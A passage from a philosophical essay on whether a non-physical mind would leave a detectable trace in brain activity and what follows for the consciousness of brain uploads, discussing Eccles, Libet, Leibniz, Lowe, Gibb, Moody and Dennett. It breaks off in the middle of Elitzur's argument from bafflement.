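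Nobody seems to have tested whether intentions make transmitter release more likely than physical causes alone would. *Consciousness and Energy Processing in Neural Systems*, a review that describes the proposal, reports growing though disputed evidence that living things exploit quantum effects in processes such as photosynthesis. But even evidence that tunnelling triggers transmitter release would not show that intentions influence it, because tunnelling could do this without a mind, with exactly the probability that physics predicts.

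### What it would take to detect a small change

How hard would it be to detect such an influence? Suppose that a synapse releases transmitter on 20 per cent of impulses, and that an intention raises this to 21 per cent. By the statistical standards used earlier for comparing a device with a neuron, the number of impulses needed in each condition is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.79) / (0.01)² ≈ 25,600.

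At five impulses a second, this takes about 85 minutes with the intention and another 85 without it. No one can hold an intention for that long, so the experimenter would have to collect the impulses over many short trials.

Recording from many synapses at once would save time. With 1,000 synapses that all changed by the same amount and varied independently, about five seconds of recording per condition would be enough. But if the mind acted on only one synapse in a hundred and the experimenter did not know which, the average change would shrink from 0.01 to 0.0001. The experiment would then need about 250 million impulses per condition, which would take 14 hours to record from all 1,000 synapses.

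Physical causes that could produce the same change are a bigger obstacle than the numbers. At many synapses, release rises with roughly the fourth power of the calcium concentration near the vesicles, so a rise of about 1.2 per cent in calcium would take the probability of release from 0.20 to 0.21. Intending to move also changes a person's attention and arousal, and with them the levels of chemicals that act on synapses. Physicalists would expect release to differ between the two conditions for these reasons alone. To support Beck and Eccles, the experimenter would have to predict the probability due to physical causes to within less than one percentage point, then show that the measured probability was higher.

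A non-physical influence could be small at each synapse and still move an arm. If 100 cells each receive 1,000 impulses within a few milliseconds, and each impulse has a 20 per cent chance of triggering a release of neurotransmitter, the cells get about 20,000 releases in total, with a typical chance variation of about 126. Raising the chance to 21 per cent adds about 1,000 releases, nearly eight times that variation. The mind would have to act on the synapses in a coordinated way, which would also make its influence easier to find in a recording of all of them. An interactionist can't easily hold that the influence controls behaviour but is too small to find anywhere, although it may be too small to find in any one cell.

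### Libet's conscious mental field

Benjamin Libet, an American physiologist, is best known for experiments in which brain activity leading up to a movement began before people were aware of deciding to move. Closer To Truth's *Libet's Conscious Mental Field* explains that he disagreed with the many writers who took these results to show that conscious decisions do nothing, and that in 1994 he proposed that experience acts on the brain. In his theory, large populations of neurons produce a unified field of experience, which in turn affects some of the neurons. This field belongs to no known category of physical field, and no instrument can detect it directly. Libet wanted to explain why activity spread over billions of cells goes with a single experience.

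In *Conscious Mind as a Field*, Libet (1996) admitted he could not say how such a field would act on the right cells, or how something that isn't electromagnetic could produce an electromagnetic change. He thought scientists could look for the effect without first answering these questions, and he had already designed a test.

A surgeon would choose a slab of cortex that contributes to a particular kind of experience, such as touch in the hand, and cut every neural connection between it and the rest of the brain. The slab would stay in place with its blood supply intact. An experimenter would then stimulate it electrically and ask the awake patient whether they felt anything. The stimulation would presumably have to be sustained, because Libet's earlier work had suggested that a conscious sensation requires about half a second of brain activity.

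No nerve signal could cross the cuts, so if the patient reported a touch whenever the experimenter stimulated the slab, Libet would conclude that the field he proposed had carried the effect. If the patient felt nothing, the hypothesis would fail. A report of touch would be a trace of the field's influence, because neurons outside the slab would have to fire differently for the patient to speak.

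Neither result would be that clear. A positive one could come from current leaking across the cuts, from ordinary electric fields or from chemicals that spread to nearby tissue. The experimenter would have to measure all of these outside the slab and show they were too weak to make neurons there respond. After a negative result, a defender could argue that the slab had stopped producing the field, since cortex without its usual inputs does not behave as it does in an awake brain. The experimenter would have to restore something like normal activity before the patient's silence was strong evidence.

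Some evidence about ordinary electric fields comes from Roger Sperry, who in 1947 made many vertical cuts in a monkey's sensorimotor cortex. The cuts should have badly distorted any such field, but they barely affected fine hand movements. Libet replied that larger fields might have survived, because current could still flow over and under the cuts, and that findings about a monkey's motor coordination need not apply to fields involved in mental functions. His reply is fair, but it also shows how easily someone who believes in a field can explain away a negative result.

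Libet called his test difficult but feasible in principle, and still described an experimental test as possible in *Reflections on the interaction of the mind and brain* (2006). According to Closer To Truth, nobody has performed it. The theory also makes no definite prediction about uploads, because Libet did not specify which groups of neurons produce the field, or whether silicon parts could. If only living neurons can produce it, an upload built from physical law would lack the field's effects, while one built from recordings would reproduce those that were regular.

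### The evidence that physical causes are enough

Interactionists reject causal closure, so the evidence for closure is evidence against their view, even though nobody has tested these two proposals. The philosopher David Papineau traces the history of this evidence in *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001). According to the summary in *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011), he thinks the evidence built up over centuries and became overwhelming only in the mid-twentieth century.

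The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides a similar history into four stages. Seventeenth-century mechanical philosophers allowed very few kinds of cause to have physical effects. Early Newtonian physics placed no real restriction on what could act on matter, so it allowed for special forces of life or mind. The discovery of the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century restricted the possible causes again, and twentieth-century physiology arguably restricted them further.

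Hermann von Helmholtz, who helped to establish the conservation of energy, was also a physiologist. According to the biographical article *Helmholtz Hermann von*, he and three colleagues rejected all explanations of life by non-physical forces and set out to base physiology on physics and chemistry. This was a research programme whose success came later. Around 1900 W. O. Atwater shut volunteers in a sealed chamber and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy they got from food to within about one per cent on average. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse by the movement of sodium and potassium ions across the membrane. Physiologists have since learned in great detail how neurons signal to one another, and they have found no special mental force.

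This record is strong evidence against any large influence on the basic machinery of neurons, but weaker evidence against a small one. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's usual fuel, releases about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If a mind supplied this much energy at each of a billion synapses every second, it would add about a ten-billionth of a watt to the roughly 100 watts a body gives off, far too little for Atwater's chamber to have detected.

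Much of what physiologists know about single neurons comes from slices, anaesthetised animals and isolated cells, where an interactionist might expect the mind to have little or no effect. J. Brian Pitts, a philosopher of physics, points out in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* that Descartes would have expected ordinary physics to hold in most of the body. Evidence from a conscious person making a decision would test interactionism more directly. Still, the channels and vesicles in that person's brain are made of the same kinds of molecules as those in a slice, and it would be surprising if they followed different rules.

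Philosophers have also questioned how far this evidence generalises. In 1970 Keith Campbell argued that recent advances made it very likely that physiology was, in principle, complete for explaining events in the brain. Bricke (1975), in *Interaction and Physiology*, replied that Campbell meant at least three different things by completeness, and that his argument against interaction failed. In the most ambitious sense, completeness means that physical laws could explain and predict everything that happens in a brain. Success with many parts of the brain makes this more likely, but nobody has come close to demonstrating it for a whole brain.

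*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* makes the related point that physics does not by itself entail that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. The laws may describe what physical causes do without ruling out others. A non-physical cause might even leave the conservation laws intact by preventing something that would have prevented the effect, just as pulling out a plug drains a bath without pushing the water. But a cause that removes an obstacle in the brain still changes what happens there, so it might leave a trace even if it violates no conservation law.

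### The objection from energy conservation

Many philosophers think that physics rules out non-physical minds influencing brains, without any need to examine brains. Leibniz gave an early version of the argument, appealing to the conservation of both momentum and energy. *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (Cucu and Pitts, 2019) states a modern version: if non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains; it is conserved there, as a matter of physical necessity; therefore no non-physical mind influences a brain.

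Conservation of energy means that the energy in any region changes only by the amount that flows in or out through its boundary. The total energy in a brain changes all the time, but energy cannot vanish in one place and reappear in another without crossing the space between. A non-physical mind that added energy in one part of the brain would therefore violate conservation even if it removed the same amount from another part.

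Edward Averill and B. F. Keating replied to the objection in 1981. They argued that energy and momentum are conserved in a system as long as no external force acts on it. Interactionists believe that the mind exerts such a force on the brain, so they should expect conservation to fail there, and this would not violate any true law of physics. The argument requires only that the mind exerts a force, not that it contains energy of its own.

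Cucu and Pitts agree with this reply and strengthen it with a theorem that Emmy Noether proved in 1918. In the usual kind of theory, which derives the equations of motion from a principle of least action, energy is conserved if the laws are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved if they are the same in all places. The converse also holds, so energy is not conserved if the laws vary with time. A mind that acts on one brain at some moments and not at others makes the equations for that brain vary with time and place. Interactionists therefore cannot consistently hold that energy is conserved, at least if quantum mechanics is left aside.

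The philosopher E. J. Lowe made an attempt of this kind, suggesting that the mind might slightly alter physical constants instead of pushing on anything. Cucu and Pitts test his idea on a simple field φ whose equation contains a constant k, which the mind can vary. They find that energy then appears or disappears at each point at the rate

½φ² × (∂k/∂t),

where ∂k/∂t is how fast k is changing. The rate is zero wherever k stays constant, so energy would still be conserved everywhere outside the brain. A spring behaves in the same way. If its stiffness rose from 100 to 102 newtons per metre while it was stretched by 10 centimetres, its stored energy would rise by 0.01 joules although nobody had pulled it any further.

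Some dualists have hoped that general relativity would help their case, because the total energy of the universe may not be well defined in that theory. Pitts disagrees, and his calculations suggest that the theory makes it harder for minds to act on bodies. In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), he agrees that interactionism implies that energy is not conserved, at least if quantum mechanics is ignored, but asks whether this is an objection or just a consequence that interactionists can accept.

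Cucu and Pitts think interactionists can accept that energy is not conserved in a brain on which a mind acts. They argue that to assume energy conservation in the brain is already to assume that no mind acts on it, which is the point in dispute. They admit that it would be unreasonable to suppose, for no reason, that conservation holds everywhere except on Venus, but interactionists do have arguments for treating brains as an exception. This reply works against the claim that physics alone refutes interactionism. But the success of the conservation laws elsewhere is still good reason to expect brains to obey them, if one finds the arguments for dualism weak.

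Cucu and Pitts conclude that a good objection to interactionism would have to come from studying the brain. Cucu suspects that the chain of physical causes leading to a voluntary action contains a conspicuous gap, which an immaterial mind might fill. But undiscovered physical causes could also fill a gap in what neuroscientists have found so far. Cucu and Pitts doubt that trying to measure whether energy is conserved in a brain would reveal much, because the answer depends on a complicated calculation from other quantities. They think it would be simpler to ask whether neuroscience leaves enough room for a mind to act.

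## Non-physical influences that would leave no trace

Some dualists give the mind a role that no physical measurement would register, so their views don't depend on neuroscientists finding a gap in physical explanations of the brain. If any of these dualists is right, a non-physical influence might not be detectable in the behaviour of neurons. But several of their views imply that it would leave a trace somewhere people seldom look.

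### Souls that keep time with bodies

In *Monadology*, a summary of his philosophy begun in 1714, Leibniz holds that souls and bodies never act on each other. A soul moves from one perception to the next according to its desires and ends, while a body follows the laws of motion. God arranged both so that they always agree, which Leibniz called pre-established harmony. When a woman decides to raise her arm, it rises because of earlier motions in her body. Leibniz wrote that bodies act "as if (to suppose the impossible) there were no souls".

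On this view, neurons always obey physical law. Souls might still have left a mark in the original arrangement of matter, since God chose it to suit them. An engineer who copied the woman's brain would copy the results of that arrangement too, so the upload would raise its arm whether or not it had a matching soul.

Leibniz would have judged whether an upload had a soul on grounds that don't depend on its behaviour. His best-known argument about thinking machines applies equally to brains. He imagined such a machine enlarged to the size of a mill, in which a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. His distinction between natural and artificial machines counts against uploads in particular. He thought a living body is a machine down to its smallest parts, whereas a fragment of a brass cogwheel is just a piece of brass. He also thought that souls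 begin only when the world begins, so engineers could not expect a new one to appear when they switched an upload on. Yet he allowed that a soul changes its body little by little, as matter flows in and out, so perhaps a soul could stay with its body through gradual uploading.

Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest, argued in *The Search after Truth* (1674–75) that God is the only real cause. On this view, called occasionalism, a decision to raise an arm is merely the occasion on which God moves it. Malebranche argued that people's wills cannot move their arms because people do not know which nerves they must use to do so.

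Malebranche's occasionalism would leave a trace, unlike Leibniz's harmony, although the mind has no power of its own in either. Malebranche's God follows general laws, some of which link movements to decisions. If the woman had not decided, God would not have moved her arm, so someone who calculated her movements from the laws of motion alone would get them wrong. Leibniz compared the two views to two ways of keeping a pair of clocks in agreement. In occasionalism a workman keeps adjusting them, while in Leibniz's harmony their maker builds them so well that they need no adjusting. A clock that somebody keeps adjusting doesn't run as its own wheels and springs would make it run. An occasionalist could reply that God always moves bodies exactly as the laws of motion require, but then the arm would rise even without the decision, so the decision would not be the occasion for its rising.

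### Experience as a by-product

T. H. Huxley argued in 1874 that consciousness accompanies the brain's working as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive's, without influencing the machinery. The comparison isn't exact, since a whistle uses up steam and an engineer could measure the loss. Epiphenomenalists have to suppose that the brain produces experience without using up anything physical.

Huxley described a French sergeant with a head wound who had spells in which he walked about, ate, smoked and even wrote letters, but did not react to pins stuck in his skin. Huxley was inclined to think him an unconscious machine during these spells, though he admitted that nobody could prove it either way. An epiphenomenalist would say that the wound caused both the sergeant's odd behaviour and any loss of consciousness, and that the loss itself had no effect.

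Experience could therefore reliably accompany certain kinds of behaviour without causing any of it. Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) uses this point to answer the objection that epiphenomenalists could never know that other people have experiences. A report in *The Times* that Spurs won a match is excellent evidence that *The Telegraph* reported it too, because both sent a reporter to the match, even though neither copied the other. In the same way, he thought, a person's behaviour is evidence of what happens in their brain, which in turn is evidence of what they feel. Jackson later gave up epiphenomenalism, but the point about evidence does not depend on it.

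The inference from behaviour to experience is weaker for an upload, because something other than living neurons produces its behaviour, and whether that thing also produces experience is disputed. Similarly, a report in *The Times* from a foreign town is weaker evidence that *The Telegraph* carried the same story if the reader doesn't know whether *The Telegraph* ever sent a reporter there.

*Respecting Privacy*, an essay on mental causation, makes the more radical proposal that scientific explanations of behaviour may mention only what everybody can in principle observe. Nobody can observe anyone else's pain, only the brain states and behaviour that go with it, so the essay concludes that experience has no place in these explanations, even as a by-product. This rule would make experience traceless, but it seems too strict. Physicists accepted quarks, which nobody has isolated, because quarks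 explained what they could observe. If neurons did depart from physical law in a regular way whenever people reported pain, scientists could reasonably consider an unobserved cause.

A harder problem is whether epiphenomenalism is coherent. In *Zapping the Zombies*, Kirk imagines an unconscious duplicate of himself, named Zob. By some quirk of natural law, the visual processes in Zob's brain cause moving pictures on the soles of his feet that exactly match what Kirk sees. Zob never looks at his soles, and the pictures have no effect on his thinking, so his thoughts are not about them. Epiphenomenal experiences would be in the same position, because the brain would cause them and they would mirror its activity without affecting it. Kirk concludes that nobody could attend to such experiences or compare them, although people plainly do attend to their experiences.

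An epiphenomenalist can answer that having an experience is a way of being aware of it, whereas having a picture on one's foot is not. This reply identifies the difference Kirk asked for without explaining it. It also leaves the related difficulty that an experience that leaves no trace could not cause anyone to talk about it. But even if Kirk's argument succeeded, it would not show that uploads are conscious, because it rules out only zombies in the strict sense, and an unconscious upload would not be one.

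### Two causes that would each be enough

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Philosophers call his death overdetermined. Some dualists think voluntary movements are also overdetermined, by a mental cause and a physical cause that would each have been enough. A physiologist would then find a complete physical cause for every movement, and an upload with no mind would still have that cause.

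But if a decision were enough by itself to raise an arm, the arm should rise even when the physical cause is blocked. A patient whose stroke has cut the pathway from the brain to the arm can try to raise the arm and fail. The dualist may answer that the decision duplicates only some earlier event in the brain, and that the arm still needs healthy nerves to move. To test this, an experimenter would have to block that earlier event, leave the decision in place, and see whether the later events happened anyway. This kind of overdetermination would leave a trace, but only when something had interfered with the brain.

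If the two causes were at all unreliable, a trace would appear in ordinary life as well. If each worked 95 per cent of the time and they failed independently, both would fail only 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). An upload with just the physical cause would fail to raise its arm 5 per cent of the time, twenty times as often as the original person.

To avoid this, the dualist can say that the two causes always occur and fail together. Lowe, in *Substance Dualism*, discusses one such view, interactive parallelism, on which laws of nature pair each mental cause of a movement with a physical one, so the mental cause leaves no trace. Lowe was an interactionist himself, but he found it surprising that the laws would take this form when so many others were possible. Leibniz could at least explain the pairing by God's choice. A physicalist explains it more simply, by saying that there is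 only one cause, which people describe in two ways.

### Lowe on causes that converge

Lowe thought the mind explains something physiologists overlook. In his example, a man is walking to a well by his usual route when the wind dislodges a slate, which falls on his head and kills him. His death is a coincidence, because the causes of his walk were unrelated to the causes of the slate's fall. If a jealous neighbour had stretched a tripwire across the path to release the slate, the death would not have been a coincidence, but somebody who traced the man's steps and the slate's fall separately, without noticing the wire, would think it was.

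Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, suggests that bodily movements may have mental causes that leave no physical trace. A physiologist who traces the causes of a raised arm back into the brain finds a branching maze of neural events that seem to converge on the movement by coincidence. A mental event may have linked them, but a scientist who looked only for physical events would not see it.

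Lowe's diagram of such a case covers four moments. Two neural events, one in each of two chains, occur at the first moment. They help to cause the mental event, which occurs at the second moment along with two more neural events. Another pair of neural events occurs at the third, and the arm moves at the fourth. Lowe points out that the neural events at the first moment are enough to bring about the movement, as are those at the third, but those at the second are not, because the mental event also has to occur.

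That gap is a trace that an experiment could detect. If an experimenter stimulated the brain to produce the second pair of neural events directly, without the first, the mental event would not occur, since nothing would have caused it. The arm would stay down, although the neurons were in exactly the state that normally comes before a movement. A simulation that calculated each brain state from the one before would go wrong at the same point. A copy built from recordings might not, because the first pair reliably leads to the third and a model could learn to skip the step between. If the experiment came out this way, most physiologists would first look for an unnoticed physical event at the second moment, and they would be right to start there.

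Lowe also had a version without such a gap. In it, the mental event causes no neural event, but makes it the case that certain neural events cause the movement. He compares this to a God who chooses which of several possible universes exists. None of these universes has a first moment, so God settles what causes what without starting anything. This does not seem to help explain how a decision raises an arm. If the same neural events would have led to the movement without the decision, the decision made no difference to the movement. If they would have led to something else, the same brain state has different results with and without the decision, and that difference is a trace.

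In *Substance Dualism*, Lowe held that when a woman decides to raise her arm, neural events explain why it moves at a certain speed along a certain path, while her decision explains why there is a movement of that kind at all. He argued that the decision cannot be identical with the neural events. If one or two neurons had fired differently, her arm would still have risen in almost the same way, but if she had not decided to raise it, it would not have risen.

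The argument seems to prove too much. If the molecules in a kettle had not moved exactly as they did, they would have moved in some very similar way and the water would still have boiled, whereas it would not have boiled if it had not been hot. Yet nobody concludes that heat is something more than the motion of molecules. The decision could likewise be a pattern that many slightly different sets of neural events would share. Lowe also rejected this, because he thought a decision had no parts, but that is close to what the argument was supposed to establish.

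He admitted that his account requires some physical indeterminism. If physical causes fixed everything, the same movement would have occurred without the decision. He thought quantum physics had removed the difficulty. But a decision that made a rising arm more likely than physics allows would still leave a trace, as with Beck and Eccles's proposal.

A simpler reply to the puzzle about convergence is that physical causes in the brain coordinate the chains that lead to an arm movement. These chains share inputs from other parts of the brain, and years of practice have shaped the connections between them. *Could Mental Causation Be Invisible?* (2018) objects instead that invisible mental causes would remove a main attraction of emergentism, the view that minds arise from brains and then act on them. That attraction is its bold prediction about what physiologists will eventually find.

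### Gibb on removing an obstacle

Sophie Gibb, in *The Causal Closure Principle* (2015), gives the mind a role that is harder to detect. In her first example, somebody throws a rock at a vase behind a barrier. The barrier would stop the rock, but someone presses a button that blows the barrier up, and the vase breaks. Pressing the button keeps the barrier from preventing the break, without pushing the rock or weakening the vase. Philosophers call this double prevention.

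On some theories of causation, causing something means exercising a power or passing on energy. An absent barrier has no powers or energy, so on these theories its absence cannot cause anything, and pressing the button only enables other things to break the vase. The causes of the breaking, such as the rock's momentum and the vase's fragility, would then not be sufficient together, because the button also had to be pressed. Causal closure as defined earlier would be false even in a world without minds, since some physical events would have causes but no sufficient cause. Philosophers who think an effect's causes are whatever it depends on would count pressing the button as a cause and could keep closure.

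Gibb then applies this to Fred, who has pins and needles. One neuron fires and makes a second fire, which would make his hand move. Fred also has a non-physical desire to keep still, which would stop the second neuron from having its effect. But his stronger desire to move his hand blocks the desire to keep still. His hand then moves, and only neurons cause the movement, though the stronger desire enables it.

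Physical double prevention is common, and physiologists can detect it. When a muscle contracts, calcium shifts a protein that had been covering the sites where one filament grips another. Researchers could show this because they could remove the calcium. Likewise, if Fred's stronger desire were ever absent while the desire to keep still was present, his hand would unexpectedly stay still, which would be a trace.

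Gibb answers that this never happens. Some earlier event in the brain causes both the first neuron's firing and the stronger desire, so whenever the neurons are about to move the hand, the stronger desire is also present and protects the movement. The desire to keep still has the power to interfere but never does. A physiologist would find an unbroken chain of neural events and reasonably conclude that nothing else was involved.

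This does seem to leave no trace. Oddly, Gibb's account also implies that an upload missing only some of Fred's desires could be more noticeable than one missing all of them. A copy with no desires would move exactly as Fred does, because it would have nothing to block its movements and would need nothing to unblock them. A copy that somehow had the obstructive desires but not the protective ones would freeze.

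Davies (2016), in *Powers, Double Prevention and Mental Causation*, finds the arrangement hard to believe. People can have any number of desires that might interfere with a movement, so each movement would need either many protective desires or a few very strong ones, and they would have to be present every time. Yet people often act on a desire without noticing any conflicting one. Gibb compares the unused power of desires to that of salt in a world without water, which could still dissolve. Davies replies that chemists have seen salt dissolve and can explain why it does, whereas nobody could ever have seen a desire stop a neuron.

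Davies also asks what happens when a desire doesn't conflict with what the body is already doing, as when a thirsty man wants to drink and his body is already leading him to a fountain. Gibb says the desire does nothing in this case. Davies answers that a desire cannot choose whether to use its powers, so it should help to produce the drinking, which would then be overdetermined. If Gibb is right, her theory implies that the mind plays no part in many ordinary actions, even though these actions first made people think that desires affect behaviour.

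### Chance that keeps its frequencies

In the work described earlier, Beck and Eccles proposed that the mind raises the probability that a synapse releases transmitter. Someone who wanted the mind to leave no trace might suppose instead that it keeps every probability the same and only chooses how each chance event turns out. A neuron with a 50% chance of firing would still fire half the time, but the mind would choose when.

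Take two neurons, A and B, whose physical state gives each a half chance of firing at every step, independently of the other. Suppose that a mind makes them agree, by both firing or both staying silent, on 60 per cent of steps. At each step there are four possibilities:

| | Chance without the mind | Chance with the mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both fire | 25% | 30% |
| Only A fires | 25% | 20% |
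| Only B fires | 25% | 20% |
| Neither fires | 25% | 30% |

A fires on 30 + 20 = 50 per cent of steps either way, and so does B, so a recording of one neuron alone would look like a series of fair coin tosses. A recording of both for 1,000 steps would show about 600 agreements, where physics predicted 500. The standard deviation of that count is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16, so the excess is more than six standard deviations. A third cell that fires only when both A and B do would fire on 30 per cent of steps, not 25. The trace is in the correlation between the neurons, which a neuron-by-neuron copy would lose, as in the earlier example of the flashes of light.

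Neurons that share inputs often fire together, so agreement on 60 per cent of steps would be surprising only if it exceeded what the shared inputs and the wiring could explain.

Tests that compare neurons in pairs could also miss an influence. Suppose neurons A and B fire independently, and a third neuron, D, fires exactly when one of them does and the other doesn't. Any two of the three look independent, but any two determine what the third does. An influence could be spread over larger groups in the same way, and 10,000 neurons contain about 3 × 10³³ different groups of ten, which is too many to check. There would still be a trace, however. If the influence is to move an arm, some cell has to respond to the pattern, and that cell will fire more or less often than it should. An investigator could look for that cell by working backwards from the muscles.

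The mind could also leave A and B firing independently but make their firing depend on something outside the brain. For example, A might fire on 60 per cent of the occasions when the woman sees a red rose and on 40 per cent of those when she sees a white one, even though her brain's physical state gives it a 50 per cent chance each time. If she sees the two colours equally often, A fires half the time overall, and the pattern appears only when somebody sorts the record by colour. The mind also could not hide its influence by suppressing a later spike for each extra one. A thousand tosses of a fair coin give exactly 500 heads only about one time in forty, so a neuron whose extra spikes were always offset would be suspiciously regular.

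To leave no trace, the influence would have to preserve the frequency of every combination, including combinations with what the woman sees beforehand and what she does afterwards. But it would then face Elitzur's objection that a random influence could not help anyone pick a red rose. The influence would determine which of the already possible histories occurred, without any connection to her reasons. An upload with an ordinary source of random numbers would be just as likely as the woman to act in any given way.

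### What this implies for an upload

The views that really leave no trace are Leibniz's harmony, epiphenomenalism, interactive parallelism, Gibb's double prevention and the kind of chance that preserves every frequency. If one of them is true, the upload's behaviour is equally likely whether it has experience or not. Let E stand for the claim that it has experience, and B for the fact that it behaves as the person would. The odds on E after observing B are

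P(E | B) / P(not-E | B) = [P(E) / P(not-E)] × [P(B | E) / P(B | not-E)].

The last fraction is 1, so the odds don't change. Someone who gave E a 40 per cent chance before the upload spoke should still give it 40 per cent after years of conversation.

An interactionist who expects missing experience to affect behaviour should take an upload's correct behaviour as evidence that it is conscious. Suppose she thinks that an attempted copy would behave correctly half the time if it had experience, and only a tenth of the time if it did not. Correct behaviour then multiplies the odds that the copy has experience by five, which raises a 40 per cent chance to 77 per cent. Correct behaviour provides no such evidence for someone who thinks that missing experience would leave no trace.

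But views on which a non-physical mind leaves no trace don't give anyone a reason to think that the upload lacks experience either. They are about what experience does, which doesn't settle which things have it. An epiphenomenalist might hold that silicon parts in the right arrangement produce experience just as neurons do, or that only neurons produce it.

Alan Turing made a similar point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to what he called the theological objection. This objection holds that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to human beings but not to animals or machines. Turing answered that this limits God's power. God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, though one might expect him to improve its brain first so that it could serve the soul's needs. The same goes for a machine. People who built one would be "providing mansions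 for the souls that He creates", and would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children.

Turing said that theological arguments did not much impress him, and he offered the reply as speculation. The reply shows that belief in souls is compatible with conscious machines, but gives no estimate of how likely God is to provide the soul. This is still useful for thinking about uploads, because people sometimes treat it as obvious that a non-physical mind could not belong to a computer.

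### Whether anyone can assess a view that makes no difference

Each person knows directly of at least one case of experience, so its existence is not an extra hypothesis. The claim that experience is non-physical and plays some undetectable role is one, and someone might object that a hypothesis with no observable consequences is meaningless, or at least not worth discussing. If a watchmaker claimed that every watch contains an undetectable elf that never touches the works, for example, there would be nothing to investigate.

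Simplicity favours physicalism over these views. Pre-established harmony requires two independent series of events to match, and Gibb's theory requires protective desires that never fail to appear, whereas physicalism requires neither. Because neither view predicts a detectable trace, experiments can't refute or support them. Gibb can fairly reply that her opponents face a similar problem, since a closure principle strong enough to exclude her enabling desires would be very hard to support with experiments that would give the same results if she were right.

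Simplicity is not decisive, however, if there are good independent arguments that the mind is not physical. Lycan, a materialist for forty years, argues in *Giving Dualism Its Due* that nobody has made a convincing case against the dualist view that minds are immaterial. Jackson's case of Mary is one of the best-known arguments that the mind is not physical. If it succeeds, a dualist has a reason to accept some extra complexity and can then ask which form of dualism best fits physiology.

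The first of Lowe's own two arguments starts from the fact that a person's thoughts do not depend on having every part of the body. A woman could have the same thoughts without the tip of one finger, so her body with the fingertip and her body without it are equally good candidates for the thinker. Lowe says there is only one thinker, so it must be neither, and the same goes for her brain with and without a given neuron. But clouds also have no exact edge, and nobody infers that a cloud is something distinct from its droplets. In any case, the argument would work equally well for an upload, whose thoughts would not depend on any single chip.

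Lowe's second argument is that he could survive having every part of his body replaced by a part of a different kind, including having his nerve cells replaced by electronic circuits that did the same job. His biological body could not survive this, so he concludes that he is not his body. Lowe takes a person to be a subject of experience, so his argument for dualism assumes that someone with an entirely electronic brain would still be there to have experiences. A dualist who denies that uploads have experiences therefore cannot use it.

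## Whether beings without experience would talk about it as we do

People complain of pain, describe their dreams and wonder whether others see colours as they do. If experience has no effect on behaviour, none of this talk depends on it. Some philosophers think that beings without experience would eventually talk differently from us.

### Moody's planet of zombies

In *Conversations with Zombies*, Moody (1994) imagines a planet whose inhabitants behave much like humans and speak something like English, but have no experience. He uses the example to challenge what the philosopher Owen Flanagan calls conscious inessentialism, the view that anything people do consciously could in principle be done without consciousness.

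Moody expects the zombies' mathematics and natural science to resemble ours, but not their philosophy. A zombie might wake with apparent memories that clash with everything else it believes, and call this dreaming. Human philosophers disagree about whether people experience dreams while asleep or, as Daniel Dennett once suggested, only seem to remember them on waking. The zombies would understand Dennett's suggestion at once, but not the other view, which most people take for granted.

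Zombies also could not make sense of the inverted spectrum, the possibility that grass looks to one person the way blood looks to another, although both call grass green. Moody thinks this problem depends on an idea of inner seeing, which the *Terminator* films also use. The audience sometimes sees through the robot's eyes, with distances and speeds displayed at the bottom of the picture. Human viewers accept this because they can imagine looking at such a display inwardly while also looking at the world. Moody thinks a zombie audience would not understand these shots.

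Moody grants that a zombie brought up among human beings could learn to talk about all these things, but claims that a whole community of zombies could not have come up with them. The sign of missing experience would therefore appear in a community's language, and questioning one zombie that had learned to talk from us would not reveal it. He also admits that a community might never have taken up these problems, so he would become suspicious only if its members still could not see the problem after a long explanation.

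Flanagan and Polger (1995) replied the following year in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, asking what Moody means by saying that zombies "could not" originate our concepts. If he means that logic or the laws of nature forbid it, one coherent story in which zombies do originate them would refute him, and Flanagan and Polger tell several. In one, zombies sometimes walk into trees, and other zombies notice, start to shout warnings, and come to call having one's light sensors pointed the right way "seeing". In another, zombies' speech centres stay partly active while they recharge at night, and in the morning they report the resulting stories, which they call "dreams".

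Zombies even have a version of the inverted spectrum. Suppose one zombie's wires cross twice. Light from grass puts it into the state that makes normal zombies say "red", but the second crossing makes it say "green". Nobody could tell from its behaviour, so a zombie philosopher could wonder which of her neighbours had crossed wires. She could then ask whether the others had any inner states like hers, and call this the problem of other minds.

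Flanagan and Polger concede that zombies would be extremely unlikely to develop such a vocabulary, but they think this doesn't matter because their dispute with Moody is about what is possible. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants evidence of consciousness. Suppose isolated communities of conscious beings would invent the inverted spectrum problem half the time, and isolated communities of zombies one time in a hundred. Finding that a community had invented it would multiply the odds that its members were conscious by fifty, even though zombies could have invented it too.

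In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) objects to this concession. He argues that if zombies behave just as we do, they are just as likely to invent words for experience, and that anyone who imagines otherwise has stopped imagining zombies. He calls a zombie a "zimbo" if it can form beliefs about its own beliefs and other inner states. A zimbo thinks that it suffers and wonders why pain has to hurt. Dennett argues that any zombie able to keep up a searching conversation would have to be a zimbo, because a questioner can always ask what it was like to answer the previous question.

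Dennett doesn't believe that a zimbo would lack anything. In his view, consciousness is a large collection of abilities to take in, compare and react to information, so explaining a zimbo's abilities would also explain consciousness. He compares consciousness to health, which can't be removed from a body while every organ keeps working perfectly.

His criticism is right about zombies that match us exactly, since they would say everything we say. But Moody describes their behaviour only as very similar to ours, and they have a history of their own. Whether such beings would come up with the inverted spectrum depends on why humans did, which no definition of "zombie" can settle. If the felt quality of colours prompted the idea, and the zombies have nothing else that would prompt it, Moody is probably right. If people came up with it because their brains keep track of their own states, any creature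 that did this well enough might come up with it too.

### Elitzur's argument from bafflement

Elitzur, whose worries about the second law of thermodynamics came up earlier, thinks he can settle it. Elitzur argues as follows:

1. People are baffled because their experiences seem to be something other than processes in their brains, and they say so in conversation, lectures and books.
2. If physicalism is true, experiences are brain processes, so the apparent difference is a mistake.
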